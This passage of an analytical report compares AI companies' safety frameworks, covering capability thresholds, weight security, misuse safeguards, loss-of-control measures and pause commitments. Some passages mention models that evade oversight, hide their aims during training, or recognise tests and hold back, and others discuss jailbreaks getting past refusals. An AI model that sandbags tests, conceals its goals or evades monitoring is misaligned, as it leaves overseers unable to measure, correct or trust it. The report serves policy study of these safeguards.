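OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, which is almost exactly what Anthropic meant by a catastrophe in 2023. xAI's threshold is much lower, at more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. California's law uses fifty people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. Google DeepMind gives no figure for "severe scale". Stelling and colleagues scored Google DeepMind at 10% for describing the harm it would not tolerate, against 75% for Meta, which names particular outcomes such as widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud.

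A complete risk tolerance specifies both a number of deaths and the highest probability of such a disaster that the company would accept. No company states a probability. On risk tolerance as a whole, Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and all the others, including Anthropic, scored below 10%.

None of the five companies fixes a passing score for its tests. Anterola and colleagues note that Anthropic used to name in advance the evaluations that would count, but version 3.2 no longer does. It calls for "a compelling argument" that the model does not significantly raise the chance of individuals or small teams causing a catastrophe. When it releases a model, Anthropic decides whether the argument is compelling. The arrangement's one strength is that the burden of proof falls on the company. Version 2.2 made this explicit: if Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a threshold,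 it would act as though the model had crossed it.

The companies differ more on the upper level. Anthropic's upper level covers help to expert teams that could do damage "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19". OpenAI's Critical level covers a model that lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that uses tools to complete the whole production process without human help. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework has no equivalent level.

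Judging by the trigger alone, OpenAI copied the substance of Anthropic's biological threshold and went further on the baseline. Google DeepMind copied only the form, because its version lacks the figures that defined "catastrophe" in Anthropic's 2023 text.

### Cyberattacks

OpenAI's cyber thresholds are far more concrete than Anthropic's. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. It reaches Critical if, without human intervention, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a general goal. In September 2026, OpenAI named Astra as its first model at the Critical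 level.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework has a single level, for a model that helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI.

Anthropic never finished its cyber threshold. Version 2.2 of the RSP lists the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" for further study. Anthropic reasoned that because the same ability helps defenders, stricter safeguards might be unnecessary by the time a model had it. It promised testing and hoped to publish updates about every six months. Version 3.0 dropped the category, according to Anterola and colleagues. Anthropic still tests its models' cyber abilities, but the policy doesn't require it to act on the results.

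The gap between the two policies became clear in April 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI both released strong models. In a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network used by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two of ten. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High, which brought its cyber safeguards into force. Anthropic's policy did not require any precautions for Mythos Preview, the more capable model, though the company may have taken some anyway.

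OpenAI defines its cyber threshold by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind defines its own by how much harm would follow, so one model could count as High at OpenAI and stay below Google DeepMind's threshold. OpenAI's approach is easier for an outsider to check because it doesn't require an estimate of harm, though people could still disagree about what counts as "reasonably hardened" or "operationally relevant". The LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* expresses moderate worry about OpenAI's thresholds, especially the one for cyber. That threshold matters more than the others because cyber is the only category in which a crossing calls for safeguards against a model that pursues its own aims.

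### Automated AI research

The concern about automated research is that AI could speed up its own development until people can no longer follow or control it. This threshold involves no malicious actor, so the main questions are how large the speed-up must be and what baseline to measure it against.

At the lower level, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy describes a model that can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". OpenAI describes a model whose effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. Both descriptions are concrete but hard for outsiders to test, because only the company knows what work its researchers do.

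Both companies define the upper level with numbers. OpenAI's Critical threshold applies when a model causes a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace "for several months". OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace. Anthropic's version 3.2 sets the line at double the rate of progress it would expect without significant AI contributions, provided that automation could plausibly explain much of the doubling. Under Anthropic's definition, if normal progress multiplies effective compute by nine in a year, double the rate would multiply it by 81, the equivalent of two normal years.

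OpenAI's fivefold figure measures calendar time between model generations, not the size of a generation, and OpenAI doesn't specify how long "several months" is. OpenAI calls the figure a lagging indicator because months of fivefold progress can be observed only after the acceleration has happened. OpenAI's leading indicator, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", has no numerical threshold. Anthropic's threshold can apply sooner because it covers a doubling that the company expects as well as one it observes.

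Anterola and colleagues worked out how the two compare. If capability grows exponentially at a normal rate r, it multiplies by e^(r × t) over t years.

- At double speed for one year, Anthropic's case, a company ends up ahead of trend by a factor of e^((2r − r) × 1), or e^r.
- At five times the speed for m months, OpenAI's case, the factor is e^((5r − r) × m/12), or e^(r × m/3).

The factors match when m is 3. Three months at five times the normal speed produce fifteen months of progress, and a year at double speed produces twenty-four, so the company is twelve months ahead in both cases. The result also holds if capability grows linearly.

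The match depends on reading "several months" as three and on assuming that progress was equally fast in Anthropic's and OpenAI's reference periods. Even then, the thresholds match only in how far ahead a company ends up. A developer that settled at three times its old speed would cross Anthropic's line within a year but might never cross OpenAI's.

Self-replication, the threshold that Anthropic defined most precisely in 2023, is no longer a main category at either Anthropic or OpenAI. Version 2.2 of the RSP lists it only as an example of an ability that "may warrant similar attention". Anthropic kept part of the old test as an early checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, but it no longer sets a number of tasks to pass. In 2025 OpenAI moved replication from its main categories to a list of risks that need more research before anyone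 can measure them rigorously. Because Anthropic dropped the threshold, rivals could not have kept copying it.

### Numbers at smaller companies

Two smaller developers put numbers in their frameworks that an outsider might hope to check.

xAI accepts a model for release if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, meaning requests for help that the model is supposed to refuse. This figure describes how well the model refuses. It says little about how dangerous the model would be without refusals, or whether the answers that slip through would help anyone. Much depends on which queries xAI picks. An attacker can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 20 chance, someone who tried twenty times would have a 64% chance of at least one answer. Real attempts aren't independent, and a jailbreak that works once tends to keep working.

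Magic, a coding start-up, requires full testing for dangerous abilities when a model scores above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming problems. Anyone with access to the model could repeat this check, which is not true of most thresholds. But skill at programming problems is only loosely linked to biological or cyber risk, so the score cannot show that a model is dangerous.

Rivals surpassed Anthropic most clearly on thresholds and risk tolerance. In the area that includes both, Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 28% and Meta 27%, ahead of Anthropic at 21%. For describing thresholds in words, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta shared the top score of 50%, while Google DeepMind got 25%.

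### Precision lost between versions

Google DeepMind is the clearest case of a threshold losing detail. Stelling and colleagues compared version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from February 2025, with version 3.0, from September 2025.

| Threshold | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | "Substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" | "Substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
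| Cyberattacks | Two thresholds with quantitative benchmarks | One shared definition |
| CBRN weapons | Named dual-use protocols and a self-replicating agent | "Uplift in reference scenarios" |

Google DeepMind removed both the number and the dates from its AI research threshold. The "2x" was only an example and never bound the company, but it showed how large a speed-up the company had in mind. "Historical rates" could mean rates from almost any period. If progress speeds up gradually and the company keeps updating its baseline, the threshold may never apply. The changes lowered Google DeepMind's scores for defining its thresholds and for its risk tolerance.

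The company describes the same revision as an improvement. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, write that they "sharpened" the definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest treatment. The framework has also expanded. Version 3.0 added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which Anthropic has never had, and version 3.1 added an earlier tier of warning levels in some domains. But the narrower focus on the worst threats did not make the three thresholds in the table clearer, and outsiders now have less information for judging whether a model has crossed them than they had in early 2025.

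xAI's case looks worse. Its draft of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, which went past the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, and in August it published a final framework without them. Stelling and colleagues report the sequence and no explanation from xAI. The company may have had a good technical reason, but it removed the thresholds just after a model had exceeded them.

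OpenAI's change is easier to defend. Its 2023 framework had four levels, Low, Medium, High and Critical, and version 2 kept only the top two. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that each remaining level leads to specific commitments. The blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* concedes that Low and Medium could be called non-functional, since everyone agreed that OpenAI could release Medium models, but objects that they helped readers compare models and notice a steady rise. Dropping them cost some transparency but did not remove any level that triggered commitments.

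### Models near the line

Even a well-worded threshold is hard to apply when a model comes close to it, as Anthropic has found with its biological tests. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the company wrote of its lower weapons threshold that "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes". The upper threshold was even harder to apply. Anthropic admitted that, taken literally, "many models already" gave significant help to people working on novel weapons. It argued that this reading missed the risks the policy was about and said it would probably revise the wording, which it did in May.

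The trials behind these judgments provide weak evidence. Anthropic had people write protocols with and without a model's help and compared their scores. Claude Opus 4 raised scores by a factor of 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the factor of 2 that Anthropic had set beforehand as its signal. The next model, Opus 4.6, was judged slightly less helpful. Anterola and colleagues note that the trials were small and had no confidence intervals, so the rise and the dip may both be due to chance. A newer model may also recognise that it is being tested and hold back.

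When companies are unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold, they assume that it has. In May 2025, Anthropic treated Opus 4 as having crossed the lower weapons threshold as a precaution. OpenAI did the same with GPT-5, while saying it had no definitive evidence. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, about three weeks before the company concluded that the model had them.

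This is the buffer that Karnofsky recommended, and it errs on the side of safety, but it makes announcements harder for outsiders to interpret. When a company says a model has crossed a threshold, it may mean that the model has the dangerous capability, or only that the company's tests can no longer rule it out. The second meaning gives much less information about the model, and readers can't tell from the thresholds themselves which one the company intends.

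### A proposal for common thresholds

Anterola and colleagues argue that a company can now claim to meet safety promises like its competitors' while using a weaker trigger that only its private tests can check, and that competitors then feel pressure to match the weaker trigger. They propose replacing these varied standards with a common minimum, measured the same way at every company, which any company could exceed.

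For misuse, they want thresholds to rest on expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiply three quantities:

expected harm per year = N × P × h

The method estimates annual harm as N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h the average harm from a success. It does this for a world without AI and a world with the model, then adds up the differences over all types of attack. The estimate for present-day cybercrime, for example, includes 80 million attempts to steal login details, of which 10% succeed and do $10,000 of harm each, for a total of $80 billion a year. A model that raised the success rate to 11% and changed nothing else would add $8 billion. The method then scales the total by how people can access the model. Public access counts as 1 and vetted access as less, while published weights can count as more because anyone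 can strip out the safeguards.

For a model as capable as Mythos Preview, the sum comes to about $68 billion of added harm a year under public access. To get below $1 billion, the developer would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access.

These figures deserve little trust on their own, for reasons the researchers openly state. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They chose most of the other inputs themselves and adjusted them to match that total. They also leave out AI's help to defenders, although nearly three-quarters of the added harm comes from common crimes such as phishing, where defensive AI is most developed. The $1 billion yardstick comes from California's law, which applies it to a single incident rather than a year's total. The calculation does show that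 the same model can be tolerable behind strict access controls but intolerable when publicly available, a difference the companies mostly leave out of their threshold wording.

Their proposed cyber trigger doesn't depend on the dollar figures. A company would have to strengthen safeguards once a model completes the 32-step network attack within a fixed budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text that models process). No model had done so before 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps in February and never finished. The fixed budget matters because models get further the more tokens they can use, with no sign yet of a ceiling.

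The researchers want to keep one lucky run from deciding the verdict, but the statistical rule attached to this trigger does not prevent that. It requires the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval to exceed zero, which happens whenever there is at least one success. One completion in ten runs, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.25%. Requiring more than one success would fix this.

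The method fails for biological weapons because there is too little evidence. Researchers can use records of cybercrime to correct a bad estimate, but sophisticated biological attacks have almost never happened, so nobody can observe how many people try, how often they succeed, or how much harm would follow. Researchers can still break an attack into stages and multiply the chances of completing each one. If one stage succeeds only once in a hundred attempts, a model that makes all the other stages easy cannot raise the overall chance of success above 1%. The practical laboratory stages are probably the limiting ones today, though new tools may be making them easier. Multiplying the chances also overstates the difficulty of a stage that can be completed in several ways.

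Most existing tests don't measure how much a model would help with the limiting stages. For example, the best models score about 52% on a test of virology troubleshooting, against about 22% for experts, and models have reached the top of the scale on written questions about planning an attack. Anthropic's trials come closest to measuring this help, but other companies don't run them and outsiders cannot repeat them. Anterola and colleagues therefore specify what a biological threshold should contain but decline to set one, which is right on this evidence. The agreement among companies is also weaker than it appears, since their lower thresholds share wording but no common measurement.

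The proposed threshold for AI research is model progress at five times the normal rate for at least three months, measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. The researchers tried it on Mythos Preview, using scores from Anthropic's own version of the index. Anthropic's models gained about 16 points a year between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. From Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, 134 days apart, they gained about 44 points a year, which is 2.7 times as fast and well below the threshold.

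The figure is above two, however, which is the speed-up in Anthropic's own threshold. This doesn't prove that the threshold has been crossed, because Anthropic's definition also requires a likely link to automation, and four months is a short period to judge by. But it does show a drawback of the common minimum. The researchers took the least demanding of the companies' thresholds so that everyone could accept it, and a minimum set that way will trigger later than Anthropic's policy should.

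InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide capability limits late in 2026. A company would have to show adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a limit. The limits would be based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next words of a text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, conceded that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, so nobody else can verify them. Altman and Brockman accept the case for shared thresholds, but their chosen measure has the defect that Anterola and colleagues set out to fix.

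### The case against fixed numbers

Companies answer that the science of evaluation is too new for fixed numerical thresholds. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic declined to set a cyber threshold and chose "ongoing assessments" over "prespecifying particular thresholds and safeguards today". OpenAI tracks only risks it can measure and keeps abilities it cannot yet measure on its research list. The Federation of American Scientists had also warned that precise thresholds might soon go out of date.

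Test results support this argument. Models now score about 93% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, so it can no longer distinguish a strong model from a dangerous one. OpenAI has acknowledged that its written biology questions are also saturated. If a company had tied its safeguards to either score in 2024, almost every leading model would now pass the threshold, and the company would have to choose between needless restrictions and a rewrite that looked like backsliding. Stelling and colleagues accept that some vaguer wording may reflect lessons like these.

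But companies apply this argument too broadly. It explains why a framework should not fix a benchmark score permanently, but not why Google DeepMind removed "2x", a rate of progress that cannot saturate, or the years 2020 to 2024, which cannot go out of date. Anthropic still defines the same kind of speed-up as a doubling and gives a worked example, although according to Anterola and colleagues its own reference years, 2018 to 2024, lasted only up to version 3.0. A company can also publish its current tests and pass marks next to a threshold worded in general terms, and replace them openly when they become outdated, as Anthropic did with its five self-replication tasks in 2023. OpenAI's 2021 baseline also needed no advance in evaluation science, only a date, and it remains the most useful fixed reference point in any company's biological threshold.

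## Safeguards required once a threshold is reached

A capability threshold binds a company only if the company has also said what it will do when a model crosses it. By METR's count, nearly every company has written something about this, but they vary widely in how much they fixed in advance. A company can name specific measures, such as a type of encryption, or only a result, such as keeping criminal gangs away from the weights. It can also promise to pick suitable safeguards later, and then nobody outside the company knows what crossing the threshold will require.

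As in Anthropic's 2023 policy, most safeguards either protect the weights or limit how people use the model. To limit use, a company trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, runs classifiers (separate programs that scan questions and answers and block the dangerous ones), and monitors accounts for misuse. Some frameworks add measures against a model that pursues aims of its own, since securing servers and vetting customers would not stop such a model.

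### Weight security

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard describes security by the attackers it has to defeat. The fullest text is in version 2.2 of the RSP, which Anthropic has since replaced. That version required Anthropic to be "highly protected" against activist and criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, most of its own employees, and state programmes that use generic techniques against many targets at once. It excluded states that target Anthropic specifically, along with about ten non-state groups with a state's resources.

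Version 1.0 set a higher standard, requiring that states be unable to steal the weights without significant expense. Version 2.2 also excludes the insiders best placed to steal them, whom it calls "sophisticated", meaning employees who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. For other attackers, Anthropic lists kinds of control, such as access limits, secure supply chains and traps for intruders, but gives few exact specifications. The only number it gives is the share of staff it expects to work on security, roughly 5–10%.

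Anthropic says it excludes the strongest attackers because an ASL-3 model should not help them much. If it did, the company's follow-up tests should show that the model needs ASL-4. Google DeepMind gives a similar reason for its biological threshold, saying that the people who would gain most from such a model have modest resources and are unlikely to be capable thieves. But a more skilled group could steal the weights and sell or publish them, which would give those people the model.

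Google DeepMind measures its own security on a scale that RAND, an American research institute, published in 2024. The scale has five levels, each defined by the attackers a company should be able to stop:

- Level 1 stops amateurs.
- Level 2 stops professionals who take opportunities as they find them.
- Level 3 stops cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- Level 4 stops the routine operations of the most capable state hacking organisations.
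- Level 5 stops the operations to which those organisations give top priority.

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it argued that no company could reach level 5 alone, because doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework pairs every Critical Capability Level with a security level. Models that reach the thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks or harmful manipulation get "2+", which is level 2 with added protection against insiders and well-funded non-state attackers, much the same attackers that ASL-3 covers. A model that substantially speeds up AI research gets level 3, and one that could replace any team of Google's AI researchers gets level 4. This is an advance on the company's first framework, which had no pairings. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* presents the move to 2+ as one of the update's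 main improvements.

Google DeepMind (2025) recommended these levels as the minimum that "the field of frontier AI" should apply, which does not commit the company to applying them. Under version 3.1, a model's security is acceptable if it reaches the recommended level, or if the company "otherwise" judges it adequate, for instance because rivals protect similar models no better. The company can also decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. Anthropic, by contrast, warned that a model with published weights might be unable to pass its ASL-3 tests.

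Google DeepMind adds that the whole field must adopt level 4. It doubts that one company's effort would do much good if others left equally capable models exposed, whereas Anthropic doubted that one company could reach the top level. Google DeepMind's argument is reasonable about the benefit to society, but it gives each company a reason to wait for the others.

OpenAI's approach is nearly the reverse of Anthropic's. It describes in some detail the security controls for a model at its High threshold and requires independent security audits, but it doesn't say which attackers the controls should keep out. Stelling and colleagues therefore scored it 10% on stating a security target, the lowest of the twelve companies. They scored OpenAI and Anthropic 40% each on the security measures.

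Two companies that are not among the leading developers wrote more. G42 scored 90% for its security targets. At one level, it requires that theft of the weights be "highly unlikely", including by state-sponsored attackers, which is stricter on paper than ASL-3. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, so the score should be treated with some caution, although anyone can compare G42's text with Anthropic's. Amazon scored highest for measures, at 74%. It describes them over nearly three pages, including the encryption standard (AES-256 GCM) and the certification of the service that holds its keys. It verifies some of them with formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about how software behaves.

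Naver and xAI scored 0% for security measures. xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". Targets and measures need separate scores because a company can do well on one and badly on the other. Meta got 75% for its targets, which at the highest level limit access to a small number of experts, but 10% for explaining how it would enforce them.

### Safeguards on use

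To release an ASL-3 model under version 2.2, Anthropic had to meet seven criteria. It had to map the ways people might misuse the model, build several layers of defence, test them with expert attackers, fix jailbreaks quickly, and state in advance what evidence would show that the safeguards were working. It also had to set rules for giving trusted users a less restricted version, and show that the same protection held when the model ran on a partner's systems. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the company had met the criteria, and had to approve the safeguards again at least once a year.

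All seven requirements describe results or procedures, and the one on expert attackers is looser than the 2023 rule, which required world-class experts to try to elicit dangerous help and fail. Version 2.2 requires tests showing that realistic attackers are "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" seriously dangerous help, but a footnote leaves the testing hours, the testers' access and the pass mark unspecified. The 30-day minimum for keeping records also became "any necessary retention of logs".

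OpenAI has a firm rule that it does not deploy a model at the High threshold until the risks are "sufficiently minimized" (OpenAI). It sets three goals for the safeguards: resisting jailbreaks, detecting harmful use through monitoring, and limiting some abilities to vetted customers. Stelling and colleagues scored this description at 75%, compared with 50% for Anthropic's. But OpenAI lists the measures for reaching these goals as "potential safeguards", and it is no firmer about the tests of whether they work. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, and OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendation, subject to oversight by a board committee.

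Google DeepMind sets a procedure but does not require particular safeguards. Staff build safeguards, test them and estimate the remaining risk. For a model at a Critical Capability Level, they also write a safety case, a structured argument that the release is safe enough. An internal body must accept the safety case before external release. The safeguards "may include" refusal training, monitoring, user verification and rewards for people who report flaws. For the misuse thresholds, the procedure covers only external release, because the company considers background checks and access limits sufficient for its own staff.

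| Company | Fixed in advance for weight security | Fixed in advance for use | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (RSP 2.2) | Which attackers must fail; kinds of control | Seven criteria for release | Pass mark for expert attacks; all of ASL-4 |
| OpenAI (version 2) | Controls and audits at High | No release at High until risks are low enough; three goals | Which safeguards it will use; the response at Critical |
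| Google DeepMind (3.1) | A recommended RAND level for each threshold | Internal review before release | The measures themselves |
| G42 | Targets for each level | Measures for three of its four levels | Use measures at the highest level |
| Amazon | Detailed security measures | A general list | Which use measures apply at which threshold |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind share the highest score for safeguards on use, 40%, and the other nine companies range from 10% to 30%. G42 ties its measures to capability levels, but Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Cohere and xAI list measures such as refusals and output monitoring without saying which apply at which level. These lists may describe good practice, but they don't work as if-then rules because a reader can't tell what changes when a model crosses a threshold.

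Stelling and colleagues also found that no company sets a measurable standard for these safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. xAI sets a numerical limit on answers to restricted queries, but that limit doesn't measure how well the model resists a determined attacker.

Anthropic defends leaving out a pass mark by arguing that the right figure depends on how well it monitors users and how fast it fixes jailbreaks. A made-up example supports this. Suppose a filter lets 1% of dangerous requests through, attempts are independent, and nobody watches the accounts. An attacker who tries 100 times then has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. Now suppose a worse filter lets 5% through, but monitoring catches 90% of the failed attempts and the company permanently bans anyone it catches. The attacker's chance of getting an answer before the ban is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.9),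 or about 5.5%, so the second system is safer despite its worse filter.

A maximum jailbreak rate would therefore be a poor standard on its own. A better standard, which the example also suggests, would limit the chance that an attacker with stated resources gets a complete dangerous answer from the whole system. Testers could estimate that chance, and a company could publish the limit. Anthropic's phrase "highly unlikely" describes such a limit without giving a number.

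*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* reviews earlier versions of five companies' frameworks. Collman, Rogero and Brewer wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects advanced AI to end in disaster by default. They argue that all five companies discuss weak safeguards as if they were robust, when protections against jailbreaks tend to fail "within days or minutes" of a model's release. They give no figures for this, and a single jailbreak doesn't necessarily provide reliable help with a weapon. But Anthropic's own criteria partly support their point, since a company that promises to fix jailbreaks quickly expects some to succeed.

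OpenAI copied the substance of the rule in version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy that a dangerous model stays unreleased until its safeguards are ready. It copied only the form of the rule on what counts as ready, because Anthropic named a test that the safeguards could fail and OpenAI did not. Google DeepMind copied only the form of both rules. It promises a review before release, but it states no standard for the reviewers beyond an "acceptable" level of risk. G42 and Amazon each went beyond Anthropic on part of weight security, G42 by setting a stricter target and Amazon by specifying more of the measures.

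### Safeguards against the model itself

Safeguards against loss of control, where the danger comes from the model's own behaviour, are the weakest. Their median score was 6%, and the highest was OpenAI's 30%. Nine companies scored 10% or less.

For a model that can do the work of a junior researcher, Anthropic's version 2.2 requires ASL-3 security and an "affirmative case", a written argument that identifies the main risks from a model with harmful goals and explains how the company has reduced them. Anthropic would have to produce this argument, but the policy gives little idea of what evidence would be good enough. OpenAI lists five conditions that its safeguards might establish. One is that the model "is not capable of carrying out tasks autonomously", which describes a model too weak to be dangerous and is no help once the model is stronger. When SaferAI did its scoring, Google DeepMind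 wrote that it was "actively researching approaches" for its highest level of this risk.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework adds a lower threshold for models that can notice details of their own situation and get around basic oversight. Once a model reaches this threshold, the company will periodically assess the risk, including the risk from important uses inside Google. If it finds the internal risk unacceptable, it will add safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. The wording is firm ("will be applied"), but the company decides what is unacceptable. Anthropic's 2023 policy had no comparable rule for a model that evades its overseers. Its main provision for loss of control was the self-replication threshold.

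### Can a company name safeguards in advance?

Companies usually defend leaving so much open by arguing that nobody can know the right safeguards for a model that doesn't exist yet. Google DeepMind writes that it "cannot always anticipate" them and may therefore decide the specific measures when a model reaches the threshold. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic made much the same argument about models far beyond the current frontier.

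The defence is weakest for weight security. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the best score is much higher for security measures (74%) than for safeguards on use (40%) because companies have long protected valuable secrets from thieves. Amazon could name its encryption standard because the standard already existed. However, Stelling and colleagues also raise the possibility that firms outside the leading group find it easier to publish ambitious rules because they are less likely to need them soon. That may well apply to G42's strict targets.

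Anthropic wrote its ASL-3 rules in 2023, when its best model was at ASL-2, and did not activate them until May 2025, twenty months later. It loosened some details in between, such as the hours of expert testing. The early version was imperfect, but publishing it before it was needed let outsiders see what had changed.

The defence that companies don't yet know which measures will work is stronger for safeguards on use, since even the best companies do badly and the methods are new. It is mostly right for loss of control, because nobody has shown how to establish that a very capable model with bad aims is under control. But this uncertainty doesn't justify leaving out the result the measures have to achieve or a deadline for choosing them. Anthropic still set itself such a deadline in version 2.2, while Google DeepMind sets none.

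Companies give the least detail about safeguards for the most dangerous capability levels. Anthropic spelled out its ASL-2 security in six areas, described ASL-3 security mostly by the results it should achieve, and left ASL-4 for later. G42 defined measures governing use for every level except the top one. OpenAI described security for High models but not for Critical ones, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted in 2025 that the company had not yet specified its response to Critical capabilities.

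Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework had required it to have safeguards in place while developing a model at the Critical level, but had not said what they would be. In August 2026, OpenAI was adding safeguards outside the published text, including stronger monitoring throughout development and stricter protections when it scales up the later stages of training, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level for cyberattacks and described the required safeguards in the same post.

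## Conditions for pausing development or deployment

A company can discover that a model is dangerous before the safeguards are ready, so a safety framework also needs to specify what the company will do until they are. The company can promise to withhold the model from customers, to stop training, or to withdraw a model that customers already have. Withholding a model stops customers from misusing it but doesn't prevent theft, because the weights exist as soon as the company has trained the model. A company with weak security therefore has reason to stop training too. METR adds that developers can detect and correct some faults only during training, for example in a model that hides its aims from them. Withdrawal matters when a company learns after release that a model is more capable, or its safeguards weaker, than it believed.

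METR's December 2025 comparison quotes the passages in which each company makes such promises. The table gives the operative words for withholding and for stopping.

| Company | Withhold from release | Stop training |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (RSP 2.2) | No release without ASL-3 safeguards or equivalent interim measures | "will pause training" |
| OpenAI (version 2) | "do not deploy" at High | "halt further development" at Critical |
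| Google DeepMind (3.0) | A list of cases in which release is acceptable | The same list, for development |
| Meta | "Do not release" at High | "will stop development" at Critical |
| Microsoft | "will pause" | "will pause" |
| G42 | Deployment "must be restricted" | Development "must be paused" |
| Amazon | "will not deploy" | None |
| Magic | Safeguards "will be required" for wide use | "will halt" |
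| Naver | "should only deploy" if safeguards work | None |
| xAI | Numerical criteria for release | None |
| Nvidia | None | "mechanisms to pause" |
| Cohere | None | None |

Only Anthropic clearly promised to withdraw a model. If interim measures failed, it would "de-deploy" the model, replace it with one below the threshold, and restore the original once it met the ASL-3 rules. If Anthropic could not secure the weights, it would delete them. OpenAI promises only that if it finds its safeguards are not working as expected, it will check the information and review whether they are sufficient. Microsoft's promise to pause deployment and G42's to restrict it might cover a model already in use, but neither company said so.

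### OpenAI's rules of 2023 and 2025

In its first framework, OpenAI planned to score each model from Low to Critical in four categories of risk, once without safeguards and once with them. With safeguards, a model had to score Medium or lower to be deployed and High or lower to be developed further.

A forecast was enough to trigger OpenAI's rule for pausing development. In one of its example scenarios, staff discover a better prompting technique and project that a model will reach a Critical score in cybersecurity within six months, once it finishes training. The Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive accept the forecast, and training stops until safeguards can hold the score at High. OpenAI still allowed work that made a model safer to continue during a halt, and it could count limiting a release to trusted parties as a safeguard.

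OpenAI copied the substance of Anthropic's pause. Both companies set a trigger that should be reached before the danger arises, stated what would happen once it was reached, and used firm wording. OpenAI also planned for independent auditors to check its test results, which Anthropic had not promised for models at this level.

Other parts of OpenAI's document were less firm. It called pausing a potentially necessary "last resort", and in one place said only that OpenAI was "aiming to keep" risk at Medium or below. The blog post *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework* welcomed the framework but found it very vague in several places, and warned that it relied on people honouring its spirit and not gaming the metrics.

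The scoring method had a more basic problem. OpenAI planned to measure its safeguards by rerunning the same capability tests on the protected model. A model trained to refuse questions about pathogens would do badly on these tests, but someone who got past the refusals might still be able to extract all of its knowledge of the subject. In version 2, from April 2025, OpenAI called this approach "flawed" and replaced it with a separate assessment of each safeguard. That change was sensible, but OpenAI also replaced the ceiling on the score with a standard of "sufficiently" reduced risk.

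Under version 2, OpenAI does not release a model at the High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, though it may continue training the model with security controls suited to that level. At Critical, it must "halt further development" until it has *specified* safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) fairly described this as a commitment to pause once a model reached the threshold, so that the company had time to work out safeguards. Taken literally, however, the halt ends when OpenAI has specified the safeguards, even if it hasn't built them. Another sentence requires sufficient safeguards during development, so OpenAI presumably intended to build them before continuing. It didn't state what happens if they are specified but unfinished.

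The rewrite also changed which models would trigger a halt. In 2023, a model that could survive and copy itself in the wild counted as Critical, but OpenAI removed that trigger when it moved self-replication to its research list. It also removed persuasion, which had a Critical level, from the framework. OpenAI lowered the threshold for cyberattacks. A model once had to find and exploit flaws "across all software projects", but now it only has to do so in many well-protected critical systems.

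### Google DeepMind's list of acceptable cases

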